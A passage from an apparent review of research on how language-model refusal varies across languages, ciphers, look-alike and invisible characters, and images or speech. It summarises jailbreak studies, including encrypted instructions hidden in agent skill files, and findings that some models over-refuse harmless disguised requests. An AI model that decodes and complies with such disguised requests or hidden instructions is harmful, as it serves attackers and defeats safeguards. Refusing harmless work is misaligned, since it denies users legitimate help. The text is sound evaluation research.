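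These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Ifebi and colleagues removed responses that were very short or in the wrong language, then counted as a success any other response that a classifier did not label a refusal. An irrelevant reply in fluent Yoruba would therefore count. Neuwinger and colleagues counted responses judged to be unsafe compliance, and found an average rate of 15.9% for the same model on HarmBench in 60 languages. The requests and languages differ, so the two results can't be compared directly, but the gap is a reason not to read the 100% as how often the model gave useful harmful answers.

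Ifebi and colleagues also varied the form of the text within a language. They tested ordinary translations, text translated back into English and then out of it again, text in a different alphabet, and English sentences with only the harmful words in another language. A single score for Korean would hide the differences they found in Aya-Expanse-8B. The model complied with 14% of the requests in ordinary Korean, 51% after the extra round of translation, and 98% when the Korean was in Latin letters.

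Their probes provide evidence on the two explanations from 2023, a shortage of safety data and weak language ability. For languages with somewhat more data, such as Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still tell harmful from harmless requests from a model's activations, even under conditions where the model often complied. The information was present but often did not lead to a refusal, as one would expect if the model mainly lacked safety data. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the later layers, which fits weak language ability better. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model itself uses the information, but the results suggest that both explanations may be right, for different languages.

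### Safety training in many languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested whether more safety data helps. They fine-tuned models on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones in 44 languages, mixed with general training data. They then used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The table gives results before and after both steps. The safety figures are averages over the HarmBench prompts in 60 languages, and the last column is accuracy on a school mathematics test.

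| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless, refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |

Harmful answers fell sharply in all three models, and by nearly as much in the 16 test languages missing from the training data. Some of these languages are closely related to one in the training data, as Bosnian is to Croatian, but Basque is not. Developers may therefore not need safety examples in every language. The result also counts against the strongest version of the language-ability explanation, under which extra safety training should have achieved little.

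The drawbacks varied by model. Olmo became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and all three models lost accuracy in mathematics, which Neuwinger and colleagues suspect was partly due to the quality of the general data. The gains may also be narrower than they appear in the table, because the same template method produced the training and test prompts. In a separate multilingual test, Olmo's rate of toxic output fell from 7.0% to 5.7%, but Llama's rose from 4.4% to 6.1% and Apertus's from 4.7% to 5.8%.

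### Agreement with the user

Refusal is not the only safety behaviour that can vary by language. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They gave six models an opinion and two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. The models wrote nothing. For a reply of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, to a prompt x, Shah and colleagues computed the average log-probability

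S = (1/N) Σ log P(t_i | x, t₁, …, t_{i−1}),

and counted a model as sycophantic when the agreeing reply had the higher S.

All six models preferred agreement more often in five languages nearly absent from their instruction data, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The gap ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1-8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. The gap changed little when the topic was dangerous. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 18.2 points on neutral subjects and 19.8 on topics such as illegal activities.

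This method avoids having to judge garbled answers, but in a language a model barely knows, its preference may reflect which reply has the more familiar wording. The similar gaps on harmless and dangerous topics are as consistent with that explanation as with a failure of safety training. Shah and colleagues' results are also weak evidence about refusal rates, because a model can prefer an agreeable reply to an opinion and still refuse a request for dangerous instructions.

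### What an English result supports

Many models are less safe in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, a gap that Lemofouet and colleagues conclude is persistent, but this isn't true of every model or every language. Llama 3.3 was safer on average on translated requests, most of Lee and colleagues' models gave less harmful content in Korean, and in another study 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English.

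Knowing a model's family helps only a little in predicting how translation will affect its safety. All three Apertus models were less safe in translation than with the English templates, but the differences were 1.6, 3.3 and 7.7 points. In the Llama family, translation lowered the rate for Llama 3.3-70B on both of Neuwinger and colleagues' test sets but raised it for Llama 3.1-8B on at least one of them.

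If a model answers a harmful request in English, that is a good reason to try the same request in other languages. A refusal in English doesn't rule out a high rate of harmful answers in other languages. For Qwen3.5, the English templates predicted the average for the translated templates to within 0.1 points, but nobody could have known that without testing the other languages. A tester who can test only a few languages should include some in which earlier versions of the same model did badly, and report the worst result beside the average. They should also send harmless requests in each language, since a low rate of harmful answers may only mean that the model refuses more of everything.

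## Ciphers, encodings and disguised text

A translated request is still in a form that many people write in, but a model has to convert an encoded one back into ordinary text, or at least work out the gist, before it can answer. The rate of harmful answers to encoded requests therefore depends on the model's decoding skill as well as its caution, and a model that can't read a cipher will look safe in a test that uses it.

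The disguises fall into a few classes. Standard encodings such as Base64 rewrite a text's bytes as other characters by a public rule, usually so that software can transmit them. Substitution ciphers replace each letter or word with another, and a researcher can invent a new one and explain it in the prompt. ASCII art arranges symbols into the shapes of letters. A person recognizes the letters at once, but a tokenizer splits them into rows of punctuation. Look-alike characters resemble ordinary letters but have different codes, and invisible characters can carry text that doesn't show on the screen. All of these methods change the string itself, so unlike unusual tokenizations, they don't require control of the token sequence.

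### Mismatched generalization

The usual explanation for why disguises work is that pre-training covers kinds of input that safety training does not. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. For example, a large model probably picks up Base64 during pre-training and learns to follow instructions written in it, but its safety training is unlikely to include Base64 examples. Deng and colleagues suggested the same explanation for translated requests, as did Geh and colleagues for unusual tokens.

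Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They labelled each reply by hand as an answer, a refusal or unclear. Replies that were off topic or showed no understanding counted as unclear. The table gives results for the most successful of their four Base64 variants.

| Model | Plain text, answered | Base64, answered | Base64, refused | Base64, unclear |
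|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 had by far the lowest rate of harmful answers in Base64, but it mostly failed to understand the requests and rarely refused them. It also failed on a harmless control request. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would have more such gaps unless safety training kept up. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

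### Separating decoding from compliance

An encoded attack succeeds only if the model decodes the request and then complies with it, so roughly

attack success rate ≈ P(decodes) × P(complies given decoded).

Suppose one model decodes 20% of encoded requests and complies with 50% of those, while another decodes 95% and complies with 10% of those. Their attack success rates are 10% and 9.5%. The models look about equally safe, but the first is five times as likely to comply with a request it has decoded. If its developer improved its decoding to 95% and changed nothing else, its attack success rate would rise to 47.5%.

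The formula is only approximate, because a model can act on a request that it has only partly decoded. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 50 AdvBench requests in various disguises. With one simple cipher, Gemini 1.5 Flash fully decoded 8% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 66%. When the researchers drew words as ASCII art, the method from *ArtPrompt* (2024), no model fully decoded more than 2% of the requests, yet attack success rates ranged from 14% to 38%. In the replies they read, models had often recovered part of a sentence and guessed the rest. A useful measure of decoding should therefore count a request as decoded if the model understood it, even if it got some letters wrong.

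These results also show why an encoded test needs a plain-text baseline. Each request had an added sentence that nudged the model towards a harmful answer. Llama 3.1-8B complied 66% of the time when these requests were in plain text, and seven of the nine disguises lowered that rate. GPT-4o complied with none of the plain-text requests but with up to 40% of the disguised ones.

### Were stronger models more exposed?

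Early experiments seemed to show that better models were less safe under ciphers. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, a framework that explains a cipher to a model, holds the conversation in that cipher and decodes the replies with a program. Human checkers reviewed 50 replies per cipher and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. The table gives the English results for requests about crime. A dash means the model produced hardly any valid replies.

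| Encoding | GPT-3.5, valid | GPT-3.5, harmful | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII character codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 gave harmful replies far more often than GPT-3.5, but it also understood far more. For ASCII, dividing the harmful rate by the valid rate gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 was apparently no less likely to give a harmful reply when it could follow the conversation. These figures are rough because the two rates come from samples of different sizes. Over all eleven categories of request, the gap in harmful rates was wider (23.7% for GPT-3.5 against 72.1% for GPT-4), but the checkers rated validity only for crime, so it is unclear how much of that gap was due to differences in decoding ability.

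The cipher may not have been the main cause. Yuan and colleagues also tried a version that kept the talk of ciphers and the harmful examples but left all the text in plain language. GPT-4's harmful rate was 70.9%, about the same as with real encodings, compared with 1.0% for the harmful examples alone. Since this version contained no unfamiliar characters, mismatched generalization to such characters can't explain the result.

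In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models randomly generated ciphers through examples in the prompt, and varied the ciphers' difficulty. On two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the cipher got harder. The models could read the easiest ciphers but often refused, and they answered the hardest ones with gibberish. Stronger models could handle harder ciphers, and within a model family the attack's peak success rate was higher on the more capable model.

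That pattern is less clear in the main results. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded most often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (86.3%), but they succeeded less often against GPT-4o than GPT-4o-mini (59.1% vs. 64.1%) and less often against Claude 3 Opus than Claude 3 Haiku (78.1% vs. 82.1%). These figures count a request as a success if any of 20 to 40 attempts worked, and repeated attempts more than doubled the single-attempt success rate on every model.

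Huang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call computational overload. A model has to translate the request, compose an answer and judge whether the request is safe all at once, and a hard cipher leaves less capacity for judging safety. They supported this by showing that accuracy on an ordinary knowledge test also fell as ciphers got harder. But easy ciphers also look more like the plain text used in safety training, so mismatched generalization could also explain why models refuse more often when the cipher is easy. A better test would use an encoding that a model reads easily but that its safety training omitted. The model would refuse normally under the overload explanation but not under mismatched generalization.

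### Current models

Models have quickly become better at decoding. In April 2025, the best model in *CipherBank* (2025) scored 45.14 on decryption problems that human codebreakers can solve. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on biology and other science questions inside 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. In an audit of three of the models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793).

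Zhu and colleagues measured how well the models answered, not how often they refused, so their results bear mainly on the first factor in the formula. If a model decodes nearly everything, its attack success rate is close to its compliance rate, and the confound almost disappears. The confound remains serious in comparisons between large and small models, or between a model and its predecessor. Some disguises are also still hard for models to read. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pictures made of text characters, and even the commercial models, led by GPT-5, exceeded 70% accuracy only in certain categories.

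Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) provide the most direct recent measurements of both factors in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*. They hid encoded instructions in skills, which are files of guidance that an AI agent loads for a specialized task. The attack succeeded if the agent decoded the hidden instruction and carried it out while doing legitimate work. The table gives results for a Caesar cipher in 139 cases.

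| Model | Decoded | Attack succeeded | Succeeded once decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 47.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 53.2% | 31.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 46.8% | 20.9% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% | 11.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

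Qwen3.8 and GPT-6 Luna closely resemble the two invented models. Their success rates are within a percentage point of each other, but Luna acted on 33% of the instructions it decoded and Qwen on about 7%. Luna's rate is based on only 21 decoded instructions, however, and it fell to 10.5% when Chen and colleagues added a second layer of encryption, under which Luna decoded 61.9% of the instructions. The rate at which a model acts on the instructions it decodes is therefore not fixed.

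A low decoding rate doesn't always mean that a model is unable to decode the text. In the Caesar test, Luna tried to decode the text in only 23% of cases. When text had two layers of encoding, Qwen sometimes decoded the first, recognized an attack and stopped, and the scoring rule counted this caution as a failure to decode.

These results are also weak evidence about how often current models answer a user's encoded request, because obeying a hidden instruction in a file is a different failure. The rates also depend on the skill files used. Chen and colleagues shortened the files for their main tests, and with the original files the two-layer attack succeeded at most 8.6% of the time on the four open models.

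The choice of disguise can change which model looks safer. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid mostly harmless instructions in trivia questions using two schemes of invisible characters. Under one scheme, GPT-5.2 followed 20.6% of the instructions and Claude Opus 4 followed 18.2%, but under the other the rates were 0.1% and 43.3%. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data explain the results but did not test this. Angell and colleagues found that cipher attacks transfer between models less often than persona attacks, and such differences may help explain why.

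Graves also found that, without tools, no model followed more than 16.9% of the hidden instructions. When the models could run code, Claude Sonnet 4 followed 71.2%, because it could write a program to decode them. A model's score in chat without tools is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent.

### Refusing everything in disguise

A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing any strange-looking text. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, in plain text and in look-alike characters. All four models could decode most of the look-alike text. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused.

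| Model | Plain text | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% |
| Tülu 3-8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% |

Llama refused harmless disguised requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. A test using only harmful requests would make it look like the safest model under the disguise. Qwen's refusal rate was still 61 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Llama's result is partly specific to this encoding, since with another set of look-alike letters it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

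Encoded attacks usually come with instructions identifying the encoding, and these instructions can cause refusals by themselves. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put them around harmless requests in undisguised text, Llama refused 83% of the requests and Qwen refused 12%. Llama's over-refusal therefore came mainly from the instructions, and Qwen's mainly from the disguised characters.

Separate safety filters have the same problem. Huang and colleagues used other models to screen conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all the attacks but also flagged 96% of harmless requests. A second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged no harmless requests but lowered the attack success rate by only 10 percentage points. A filter may need to be as capable as the model it protects (safety-capability parity), but that was not enough in this test.

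### Building a fair encoded test

A fair test measures decoding separately. Testers can give each model harmless requests in the same encoding, with the same instructions and similar subjects and lengths, and ask it to decode them. The requests should be harmless because a model may decline to decode a harmful one that it can read. They should also be real sentences, since Handa and colleagues found that models decoded random strings much less successfully. Testers should then ask the model to answer the harmless requests, to find out how many it refuses.

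Probing a model's activations for signs of decoding is a less reliable substitute. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied probes trained on plain text to two safety filters under 19 encoding conditions. By a standard significance test, the probes appeared to detect harmful content in 17 conditions for one filter and 12 for the other. But harmful and harmless requests differed in length, which a probe can detect even if the filter hasn't decoded the text. After controlling for length and for encodings that the underlying models couldn't read, only four conditions per filter remained, and none was a true cipher. The filters blocked almost nothing written in ciphers, but the probes could not show whether the filters had failed to read it or had read it and let it through.

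The judge has to decode the model's reply before scoring it. Yuan and colleagues did this with a program, and Huang and colleagues then had people remove false positives. Without such care, scoring errors can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The refusal judge that Zhang, Xu and colleagues used counted a reply that merely repeated the encoded text as a refusal. Another judge they tried flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain-text requests as successful jailbreaks.

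Whether testers should match a cipher's difficulty across models depends on what they want to measure. To compare how cautious models are, they can adjust the cipher until each model decodes about the same share of harmless requests, say 90%. Differences in how often the models give harmful answers then mostly reflect their willingness to comply, but the models no longer receive identical prompts. To learn how much risk a particular cipher poses, testers should use the same cipher for every model and report the decoding rate beside the attack success rate. A low attack success rate that comes from poor decoding should count as temporary, since the next version of the model may read the cipher easily.

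## Requests made through images and speech

A picture of a typed request, or a recording of someone reading it aloud, contains the same words as the text, but the model receives them as image patches or segments of audio instead of text tokens. A model that learned to refuse typed requests may or may not refuse the same requests in these forms.

### Two ways to build a model that sees and hears

The first design starts with a finished language model and adds an encoder, a network that turns an image or recording into a series of vectors. A projector, usually a much smaller network, then converts these into vectors that the language model can take in. If E is the model's table of vectors for text tokens, V the encoder and P the projector, the two routes are

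text token t → E[t]

image → P(V(image)) = v₁, …, v_m.

In the second design, developers train the model on text, images and sometimes sound from the start of pre-training. This kind of model, called natively multimodal, may still contain an encoder, but its parts are trained together.

The encoder-and-projector design suggests why safety training on text might not work for images. Typed text can only produce vectors from the table E, and safety training teaches the layers to refuse certain sequences of these vectors. A projector can produce vectors that aren't in the table. Attackers can exploit this by tuning an image's pixels, but the tests below use ordinary pictures and recordings. Refusal should carry over only if the layers turn a picture of a word into the same abstract features as the typed word.

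*Text2VLM* (2025) found that text in images weakened safety more than typed text did in the open models it covers, even though they read text in images less well. The paper suggests that the cause is a poor match between encoders and language models that developers trained separately. If that were the main cause, natively multimodal models should do better.

### Does refusal depend on the design?

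Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared ten models, six with an added encoder and four natively multimodal. They presented 472 harmful requests in three forms: typed, typed with a blank image attached, and written inside an image. In the third form, the typed text was only a neutral sentence asking for the steps of the activity shown. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

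| Model | Design | Typed | Typed, blank image | Written in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | added encoder | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | added encoder | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | added encoder | 97.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | added encoder | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | added encoder | 92.3% | 91.2% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | added encoder | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.1% |
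| Qwen3.5-9B | native | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | native | 98.5% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 4-31B | native | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | native | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% |

Refusals fell when requests were shown as text in an image instead of typed, by an average of 5.7 points in the models with an added encoder and 4.2 points in the native ones. The largest drop, 17.5 points, was in a native model. There are too few models to rule out a modest benefit from native training, but knowing a model's design would have helped little in predicting its result.

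Refusal rates varied much more between models when the image showed the harmful activity instead of describing it in words. With the same neutral sentence, they ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, and every model refused pictures less often than written descriptions. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the written versions. Li and colleagues conclude that models refuse text in images because reading it activates their text-based safety training.

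They tested this by looking for individual neurons that cause refusal. With typed requests, they found 48 to 130 per model, at most about 0.01% of the total. They then disabled these neurons by fixing each one at its average activation on safe requests. Refusals of typed harmful requests fell by 43 points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral sentence fell by 20. When they repeated the search with pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. The pattern was similar in both designs, although in some models disabling the neurons found with typed requests mainly removed the stock wording of refusals.

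*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on wording. When researchers kept the same unsafe image but changed the accompanying text from harmless to openly harmful, the activations of two models moved strongly towards refusal.

### How far text safety training reaches

The neuron results suggest that safety training on text should give some protection against harmful images, and a retraining experiment supports this. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) built parallel versions of 972 harmful requests for *Omni-SafetyBench*. In the versions below, the harmful phrase appears as text in an image or as synthetic speech, and a typed instruction refers to it. They also asked each model to describe the input, as in a fair cipher test, and calculated a conditional attack success rate from only the cases the model understood.

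They gave MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small open model, extra safety training with four different datasets. The table shows its conditional attack success rates.

| Extra safety training | Typed | Phrase in image | Phrase in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% |
| Text (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% |
| Text (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Images and text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% |
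| Images and text (SPA-VL) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% |

Text training cut harmful answers to typed requests by half or more, but cut harmful answers to phrases in images by only 19% to 35%. The datasets with images worked much better on images. They also cut harmful answers to spoken requests by about two thirds, although they contained no speech. Developers may therefore not need equal amounts of safety data for every type of input. Similarly, Neuwinger and colleagues found that training in 44 languages also protected models in other languages. But the datasets also differ in content and training method, so the images may not explain the whole advantage.

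Training on mixed inputs doesn't guarantee that a refusal learned from text will cover images. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested Janus-Pro, which both reads and generates images. Researchers taught the model a rare phrase for pictures of feet (a harmless stand-in for unsafe content), then trained it in text to refuse requests for such pictures. It refused 89% of direct requests but could still draw the pictures when a request used the rare phrase. The failure was in generating images rather than reading them, but it shows that a model can learn a rule about a word without applying it to everything the word refers to.

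### The same request in three channels

Most recent models refuse plain harmful requests at similar rates whether the request arrives as text, an image or speech. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to six models as typed text, as an image of the text and, where possible, as synthetic speech. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Model | Typed | Image of text | Speech |
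|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | – |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% |

None of GPT-4o's valid responses to images fully complied with the request, so its 71% refusal rate is less alarming than it looks. That rate excludes empty or unusable responses. Each other model's refusal rate varied by no more than four points across channels.

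Pan and colleagues may have found such large gaps because of how their benchmark divides requests between channels. The benchmark also has versions that put the whole request into one channel. On these, MiniCPM-o-2.6's conditional attack success rate averaged 17.6% across text, image, video and speech. The rate for text alone was 15.6%, which implies an average of about 18% for the other three. When the request combined typed text with an image, video or recording, the average was 47.3%. Ten of the eleven models tested gave more harmful answers to such combinations than to single-channel requests. The combinations include generated pictures and noisy recordings, so the division of the request is not the only difference. Still, a model that is safe on spoken requests may be unsafe when a typed sentence refers to a recording.

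When models refuse nearly all plain requests, tests that use only those requests can also miss differences that appear under attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore tried Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, first in typed text and then with the channel changing from turn to turn. It fully succeeded in 28.5% of typed conversations and 24.0% of mixed ones. Switching channels did not reliably help the attacker in any of their 24 comparisons.

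Older and smaller models have larger safety gaps between typed and image-based requests. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested one model from each of three open families, and attack success rose by an average of 11.6 points when whole instructions were moved from typed text into images. *MSTS* (2025) has 400 prompts that combine text and an image. MiniCPM-2.6 was safer on text-only versions of these prompts, while GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of prompts in either form. Of MiniCPM's responses to the combined prompts, 9.0% were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3% for the text-only versions, so its safety rate on images partly reflects misunderstanding.

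Text can also draw more harmful responses than images or speech. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time when the harmful content was in the text and 32.3% when it was in the image, though the requests were different. For speech, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences that varied by model. Phi-4's responses were more toxic when the same prompts were spoken, and Qwen2's were more toxic when they were typed.

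### The effect of a blank image

Putting a typed request into an image changes both the form of the request and whether the prompt has an attachment. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the attachment by adding the same blank white image to typed requests. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals rose from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. On neutral requests, refusal rates changed by no more than two points for three of the four commercial models. The blank image also lowered attack success on borderline harmful requests by 5 to 18 points.

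A vendor's separate safety filter can't be the only cause of the extra refusals. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B themselves with no filter, and its refusal rate on sensitive but harmless requests still rose by about 30 percentage points when a blank image was added. Three other open models showed no such increase, so testers can't correct for the effect by subtracting the same amount from every model's refusal rate. In the three commercial models that were affected, telling the model to ignore the image reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points.

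A better baseline for an image of text is therefore the typed request with a blank image attached. Using it changes some of Li and colleagues' results considerably. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals to requests in images were 13.3 points lower than for plain typed requests, but 23.3 points lower than for typed requests with a blank image. For GLM-4.1V, the better baseline reduces the drop from 17.5 points to 10.1.

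### Systems that read text as pictures

Some developers now turn text into images to save computation. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that can recover more than ten text tokens from each image token. Another system, Glyph, renders long documents as images to fit them into fewer tokens. If this method spreads, a user could type an ordinary request and the model would receive it as an image.

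*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of Glyph's rendering approach by applying it to ordinary multimodal models. There seems to be no published safety test of Glyph or DeepSeek-OCR themselves. Song and colleagues put 770 harmful requests into a role-play jailbreak and rendered them as images at different levels of sharpness. Models answered almost none of the requests when the text was illegible. When it was sharp, the attack succeeded about as often as it did with typed text. At intermediate sharpness, models could read most of the text but refused less often. The table compares typed requests with each model's least safe level of sharpness.

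| Model | Typed, attack success | Image, attack success | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 36.7% | 86.2% | 95.4% |

Choosing each model's worst level after seeing the results exaggerates the gap somewhat, but chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 0% to 42.9% over 770 requests. Compressing more text into each image saves money but makes the text harder to read, so a safety test on sharp text may be weak evidence of how safe a system is when it reads compressed text.

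Song and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading leaves less capacity for judging safety, which is close to Huang and colleagues' explanation for ciphers. As evidence, they trained probes on typed text and applied them to images. The probes detected harm in the model's early layers when the text was sharp, but only in later layers when it was degraded. This shows that the model recognizes the harm later, but not that it has run out of capacity. Mismatched generalization could produce the same delay, because degraded text is less like the data in ordinary safety training.

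### Images and language together

Language and input channel may also interact. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested this with 363 adversarial scenarios about illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, and professional translators put both into Mexican Spanish. The researchers sent all four versions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Nine native speakers rated the English responses for harm from 1 to 5, and nine others rated the Spanish ones, giving 52,272 ratings.

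Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, even if the rater found the response only mildly harmful. The rates below are shares of ratings, not of requests.

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
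| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Pixtral Large was the least safe model in English, and Qwen Omni was the least safe in Spanish. Ford and colleagues note that no single correction to the English scores could reproduce the Spanish ranking. But the reversal also appears in the text-only condition, so images didn't cause it. It comes mostly from Pixtral, whose rate over both versions was 18.5 points lower in Spanish than in English, while Qwen's was 4.4 points higher.

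The reversal is also less certain than one would expect from the number of ratings. In Spanish, the two models' overall rates were only 3.6 points apart, based on 726 responses from each. Nine ratings of one response are not nine independent tests of a model. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between prompts and between raters but not between individual responses, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Pixtral's large fall is much harder to attribute to chance variation in the responses.

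The effect of images did not carry over reliably from one release to the next. When Van Doren and Ford tried the same English scenarios on earlier models, GPT-4o's rate was 30.1% with text and 8.4% with images. GPT-5's two rates were nearly equal, so a tester who assumed from GPT-4o's results that images made OpenAI's models safer would have been wrong about GPT-5.

### One mechanism or two?

Ford and colleagues' main claim is that role-play attacks became weaker in Spanish (an odds ratio of 0.45) and explicitly harmful images became stronger (1.58). They infer that failures involving language and failures involving images have separate mechanisms.

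Those odds ratios are easy to misread, because each compares one kind of attack with another. In English, the odds of success for role-play were 3.21 times those for attacks that add distracting noise. In Spanish, they were 1.46 times as high, and

1.46 / 3.21 ≈ 0.45.

Likewise, the odds of success in English were 1.38 times as high for a harmful image as for text embedded in an image. In Spanish they were 2.19 times as high, so harmful images did better relative to embedded text, by a factor of about 1.58. Embedded text is also a visual attack, but it depends on translated words. The result doesn't establish that harmful images succeeded more often in Spanish than in English. Overall, prompts with images succeeded less often in Spanish, at about 22% compared with 26.7% in English.

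Ford and colleagues argue that safety training relies on English feedback, so models learn to recognize role-play and persuasion as attacks mainly in English. A further difficulty with this explanation is that the same tricks should then work better in Spanish, where the model is less prepared for them. A simpler possibility is that red-teamers wrote the attacks in English and translation weakened their wording, as may have happened in the Korean tests. Harmful images would lose less of their effect because they depend less on wording. Ford and colleagues reply that a uniform cultural mismatch would weaken every attack equally, but translation could weaken some attacks more than others. They concede that they can't fully rule out the translation explanation.

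The raters are another possible cause, since each language had its own group. General leniency among the Spanish-speaking raters can't explain the reversal between Pixtral and Qwen, because it would have lowered every model's rate. But the groups could have differed over particular kinds of content, such as role-play fiction or images. Ratings can also vary considerably between rounds of testing within one language. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives English rates of 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27% for GPT-5 on what appears to be the same benchmark, compared with 11.3% and 18.1% in Ford and colleagues' data.

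The authors work for Appen, a company that sells data annotation. They recommend that developers have native speakers attack models and rate their responses in each language before release. This advice suits Appen's business, but it may well be right. The authors have published their data and analysis scripts.

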